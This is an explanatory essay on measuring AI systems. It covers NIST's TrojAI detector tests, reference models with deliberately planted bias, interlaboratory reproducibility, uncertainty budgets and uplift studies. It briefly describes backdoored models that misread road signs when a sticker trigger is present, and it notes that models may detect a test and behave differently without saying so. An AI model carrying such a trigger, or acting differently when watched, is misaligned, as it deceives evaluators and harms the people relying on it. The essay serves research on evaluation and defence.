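Researchers need a model with a known bias to check a bias test, just as a laboratory needs a known weight to check a balance. The easiest way to get such a model is to build one.

NIST has done this for security in TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research funder. TrojAI uses secret test data to evaluate detectors of Trojans, which are hidden behaviours in a model. A classifier with a Trojan might read every road sign correctly until someone puts a yellow sticker on one. NIST builds the reference data and runs the leaderboard for the competing detectors. Because the organisers know which models contain a Trojan, they can count each detector's misses and false alarms exactly as in a face recognition test.

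A test on models with planted Trojans is less informative about ordinary models. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the planted Trojans and raises a false alarm on 5% of the clean models. If 1 in 1,000 models in everyday use had a Trojan, then among 100,000 of them the detector would flag 90 of the 100 with Trojans and 4,995 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Nobody knows the real proportion of models with Trojans, and no collection of purpose-built models can reveal it.

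The builders can also plant only the kinds of Trojan they have thought of. A detector may learn to recognise traces of the planting method, such as an unusual pattern in the weights, and then miss a Trojan that an attacker planted in another way. Clinical chemists have a similar problem with reference materials. A solution of cortisol in pure water has a known concentration, but some methods that measure it correctly give wrong results on blood, which contains many other substances. Chemists call a material "commutable" if it behaves like real patients' samples across different methods, which is one reason they dissolve the cortisol in human serum. AI researchers would have to show something similar for their reference models, by checking that methods that agree on the purpose-built models also agree on ordinary ones.

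Interpretability researchers already use known mechanisms on a small scale, including artificial data with known features and hints planted in exam questions. A simple program could similarly add a known bias to a model. If a lending model approves 60% of women, the program could turn 10% of those approvals, chosen at random, into refusals. This would add an average of 6 percentage points to any gap in men's favour, and a working bias test should show the increase.

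| Approvals turned into refusals | Gap added | Reading of an imaginary bias test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 3.0 points |
| 10% | 6 points | 6.6 points |
| 20% | 12 points | 10.2 points |
| 30% | 18 points | 13.8 points |

This test registers only 0.6 points for every point of added gap, so its users should divide any change in its readings by 0.6. The starting value of 3 points is harder to explain, because the lending model may already have had a real gap of 5 points, or the test may read 3 when there is no gap. Chemists who can't obtain a sample free of a substance also add a known amount of it to the sample they have, and they are left with the same doubt.

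To build bias into a chatbot, researchers would have to change its writing rather than a yes-or-no decision, perhaps by training it to write weaker recommendation letters for women. Training may have side effects, though, and someone would have to measure how much weaker the letters became. A reference model for bias in free text is therefore only as reliable as the human readers who assign its bias value. For transparency, researchers could build a set of company documents with known omissions and count how many the scorers miss.

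### Comparison between laboratories

Even a well-validated test may give different results in different hands. Metrologists find out how different by sending identical samples to several laboratories. They separate the scatter when one laboratory repeats its own test (standard deviation s_r) from the spread between laboratories (s_L), and combine the two:

s_R = √(s_r² + s_L²)

If repeated scores within one laboratory have a standard deviation of 1 point and the standard deviation between laboratories is 3 points, the reproducibility standard deviation, s_R, is about 3.2 points. Two laboratories testing the same model could easily report scores nearly 9 points apart (1.96 × √2 × 3.2). A reader who knew only the scatter within each laboratory would expect the scores to be within 3 points of each other and would probably conclude that the laboratories had tested different models.

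The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is the natural organiser of such comparisons. It brings together institutes from nine countries and the European Union, and began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its first joint exercise, the network tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, to explore questions of method and begin developing common practices, not to produce new findings about safety. Starting with method was sensible because estimating s_L requires a fixed method and several repeats at each institute, and the institutes first had to find out where their methods differed.

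The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced the resulting list of agreed practices and open questions the following February. In July they completed a fuller guide for outside evaluators, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Its advice on defining what a test measures repeats parts of Bean and colleagues' checklist almost word for word, so their validity review has already had some influence.

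To make results comparable, the guide recommends always grading every model's answers with the same criteria and the same grader. Whether to also use the same prompt depends on the aim. An identical prompt shows which model handles that prompt better, but it may suit one model badly, so the result is weak evidence of what that model could do with a better prompt.

Two laboratories can follow the same written method and still test different things. Companies that host the same open model may run it at lower numerical precision or let it read less text at once, and a software fault can degrade it without any visible sign. Answers vary even at a temperature of zero, partly because of how the host groups requests. NAAIMES therefore recommends recording the provider, model version, code and settings, and comparing a few early results with published scores. The comparison catches large faults,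 but it could also tempt an evaluator to keep adjusting the set-up until the score matches the developer's own.

Another recommendation makes scores less precise. Evaluators who adjust prompts to get a model's best performance should do so on one part of the questions, typically 70 to 80%, and report results only from the rest, so that they don't tune the prompts to the questions that produce the score. If they use 750 of 1,000 questions for tuning, the standard error of an 80% score rises from 1.3 percentage points to 2.5. NAAIMES calls the 70 to 80% figure a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark doesn't need such a big tuning set.

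The guide covers little of what this field most lacks. It deals mainly with capability tests that a program or another AI model can grade. It excludes attacks on models, tests of how a model is inclined to behave (which would include most tests of bias in chatbots), agents, and studies with human participants. This scope is practical because new evaluators will probably start with automated capability tests. But NAAIMES warns that automation can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable", and standardising those tests first adds to that pressure.

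UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the next guides will pay particular attention to agents. It also summarises members' papers. Canada's institute, for example, argues for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding details that would leak test questions or help someone misuse a model. France's institute recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only if the result could change a decision.

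Much of the network's July guide builds on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), a draft of voluntary guidance. The draft has three parts, on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The part on analysis matters most for comparisons because the network's guide does not cover how to interpret results. NIST released the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Researchers at Princeton, for instance, sent findings on the reliability of AI agents (Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026)). The network's guide still cites the January draft.

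Testing every model in one laboratory avoids variation between laboratories. NIST scheduled a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation, to start in July 2026. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, organisations can submit private datasets, each with a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the models on data that their developers have never seen and publishes the results with the developers' names.

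| Task | Trials | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Spotting public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

All three metrics measure how well a model does its task, so the programme so far strengthens the measurement of accuracy, which was already the strongest. The last one does at least make a value judgement explicit. In its usual form, a detection cost function is

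cost = C_miss × p × miss rate + C_false × (1 − p) × false alarm rate

where p is how often the event occurs and the two Cs are the costs of each kind of mistake. With fires in 1% of images and a missed fire counting ten times as much as a false alarm, a system with 40% misses and 1% false alarms beats one with 20% misses and 5% false alarms, at 0.05 against 0.07. If a missed fire counts a hundred times as much, the order reverses.

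With 10,000 trials and an error rate of 10%, the standard error is only 0.3 percentage points. But NIST's *FAQs* warn users not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, at least until the programme has many more of both. The same arrangement would work well for measuring bias. A bank could submit loan applications labelled with each applicant's group, and NIST could report error rates for each group without making the bank's data public.

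NIST is also working on tests tailored to particular uses. In August 2026 it released a draft, AI 200-2. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces the draft by noting that requirements and methods vary greatly between fields. Including the same core questions in every tailored test would keep the results partly comparable.

### A full uncertainty budget

Most published error bars cover only uncertainty from the choice of test questions. A metrologist would list everything that might have shifted the result, estimate the size of each effect and combine the estimates in an uncertainty budget.

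Consider an employer that uses a chatbot to write assessments of job applicants. Graders read each assessment and decide whether it recommends an interview. The chatbot recommends 30% of 200 women and 40% of 400 men, a gap of 10 points. The standard error from sampling is

√(0.3 × 0.7/200 + 0.4 × 0.6/400) ≈ 0.041

or 4.1 points. Doubling it gives a margin of about 8 points, so by the usual calculation the gap is larger than chance would explain.

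The tester then tries several equally reasonable wordings of the prompt on the same applications, and the gap varies with a standard deviation of 3 points. A wording that makes the chatbot equally more generous to everyone doesn't add to this variation, because the gap stays the same. Switching graders changes the gap by another 2 points.

| Source | Standard uncertainty | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling of applicants | 4.1 points | 16.5 |
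| Wording of the prompt | 3.0 points | 9.0 |
| Disagreement between graders | 2.0 points | 4.0 |
| Combined | 5.4 points | 29.5 |

If the sources are independent, the combined uncertainty is √29.5, or about 5.4 points. Doubling it gives 10.9, so the range for the gap is about −1 to 21 points. The tester can no longer rule out that the chatbot treats men and women alike, but can't conclude that it does, because a gap of 20 points would fit the results equally well.

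A budget also shows where to spend money. Averaging the gap over four wordings would halve the uncertainty from wording to 1.5 points and reduce the doubled total to 9.5, just below the gap. Reaching 9.5 by adding applicants instead would take about 70% more of them. Rerunning a chatbot is cheap, while real applications from women may be hard to obtain. Even an infinite number of applicants would leave a doubled uncertainty of 7.2 points from wording and grading.

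The measurand determines which items belong in the uncertainty budget. An employer that will always use one fixed prompt wants to know the gap for that prompt, so it can leave prompt wording out of the budget. A vendor that advertises the chatbot to a thousand employers, each with its own prompt, has to include prompt wording. Two honest testers could therefore publish different uncertainties for the same data, and a reader needs to see the budget to understand why.

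Random disagreement between graders is also easier to deal with than a shared error. If every grader reads the same faint praise as a recommendation for men but not for women, they will agree perfectly and the budget will show nothing. This is a particular danger with AI graders, which NAAIMES says evaluators should check against human judgements on a representative sample. It mentions a technique called prediction-powered inference, which uses such a sample to correct the result:

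corrected rate = AI grader's rate on all outputs + average of (human − AI) on the sample

An AI grader might flag 12% of 10,000 chatbot replies as demeaning, with a standard error of 0.3 points. People and the AI grader then both grade another 500 replies. The AI grader alone flags 4% of these and the people alone flag 1%, so the correction is −3 points and the corrected rate is 9%. Its standard error is about 1.0 points, three times the AI grader's, but the AI grader's standard error doesn't account for its bias. Using the 500 human grades alone would have given a standard error of about 1.3 points, so adding the AI grades improved precision about as much as 250 more human grades would have. The method treats the human grades as ground truth, which is a strong assumption for a concept as contested as "demeaning".

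NIST's 2021 plan described related projects to reduce the need for human labelling, including one that lets the tester choose interactively which items people should label, so that each label reduces uncertainty as much as possible. The statistical models in AI 800-3 can separate variation between questions from variation within them. Testers still lack typical values for the size of each source of uncertainty. They cannot look up how much the wording of a prompt usually changes a gap between groups, as an engineer can look up how much steel expands with heat, so each tester has to measure it afresh or leave it out. NAAIMES asks for "appropriate uncertainty quantification" and gives standard errors and confidence intervals as examples, without saying which sources they must cover. A standard that required an uncertainty budget with named items would produce those typical values within a few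 years, because testers would have to publish them.

### Evidence from the field

A gap in a laboratory test matters mainly if it predicts what will happen to applicants. Laboratory tests are especially poorly suited to rare harms. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 1 of 10,000 conversations, a test with 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of finding nothing. A service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 cases daily, which could be studied by anyone monitoring the service.

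Models may also behave differently when the input suggests that they are being tested. NAAIMES advises evaluators to report any sign that a model has detected a test, and adds that a model may detect one without mentioning it. Customers usually use a model as part of a larger product, which may also include filters, a database and staff who check the output. UK AISI summarises guidance from Singapore's institute on testing such systems as a whole.

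NIST launched a programme for this kind of testing, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), on 28 May 2024. Its pilot put each application through tests of the model, attempts by people to make it misbehave, and trials with ordinary users. This combination is valuable because if an application does well in the model tests and badly with users, the fault lies in what the model tests left out. In its slides of March 2026, NIST describes ARIA's purpose as giving organisations resources to evaluate their own systems and informing decisions about the effects of AI in use.

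After release, the evidence has to come from monitoring. NIST's report on the subject, AI 800-4, draws on practitioner workshops and a literature review to identify current practices and challenges. Monitoring is itself hard to measure with, because most harm comes to light only if someone reports it. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice 100 times a day and users report 5% of those cases, the company sees 5. If a new "report" button raised that share to 10%, complaints would double even though the chatbot was as safe as before. A company could estimate the share by having experts read a random sample of conversations, but if only 1 in 10,000 contained dangerous advice, they would have to read a great many.

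Testing whether laboratory scores predict harm requires data on many systems. Researchers could take 20 hiring tools, measure each one's gap between men and women in the laboratory, and compare it with the gap among real applicants a year later. If they found a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77, so the laboratory test could be nearly useless or very good. With 100 tools, the interval would narrow to about 0.34 to 0.63. No single company has 100 hiring tools, so the larger study would need data from many employers, and probably a law or a public institute to collect them. Without such a study, a regulator who limits a laboratory score is guessing how much harm the limit prevents.

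Experiments can give firmer answers to narrower questions. In a human uplift study, researchers randomly give some people an AI system and compare their performance with that of people working as they otherwise would. METR (2026) published the reflections of a researcher who ran one in biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice with such a model could carry out laboratory work that was otherwise beyond them, so the researcher tested this over the summer. In the post, published in February 2026, almost a year after the scores that prompted the trial, the researcher complains that studies of such depth often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

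Cost is the other difficulty. If 5% of novices complete a procedure without AI, a study needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI doubles the rate, and each of them needs bench space and supervision. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners about problems like these. The emerging solutions it describes include standard task libraries and evaluation set-ups with version numbers. Both would let researchers combine several small studies, which they can't safely do while every team invents its own tasks.

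NIST has also begun to write guidance here. Its draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), dated 24 November 2026, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. It comes from the Center that published the open questions. NIST has since renamed the Center and now abbreviates its name as CAISSI.

Paskov and colleagues define uplift studies as measuring the effect of AI on human performance, but the same design would work for the risk attributes. An employer could give the CV-screening chatbot to a random half of its recruiters and compare the gap between men's and women's selection rates in the two halves. This would show whether the chatbot makes hiring less equal than it already was, which matters more to applicants than the chatbot's gap on its own. But it would take more data. With 200 women and 400 men in each half and selection rates like those above,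 the difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of 5.7 points from sampling alone, so the employer would need to see a difference of more than 11 points to be confident that the chatbot had widened the gap.
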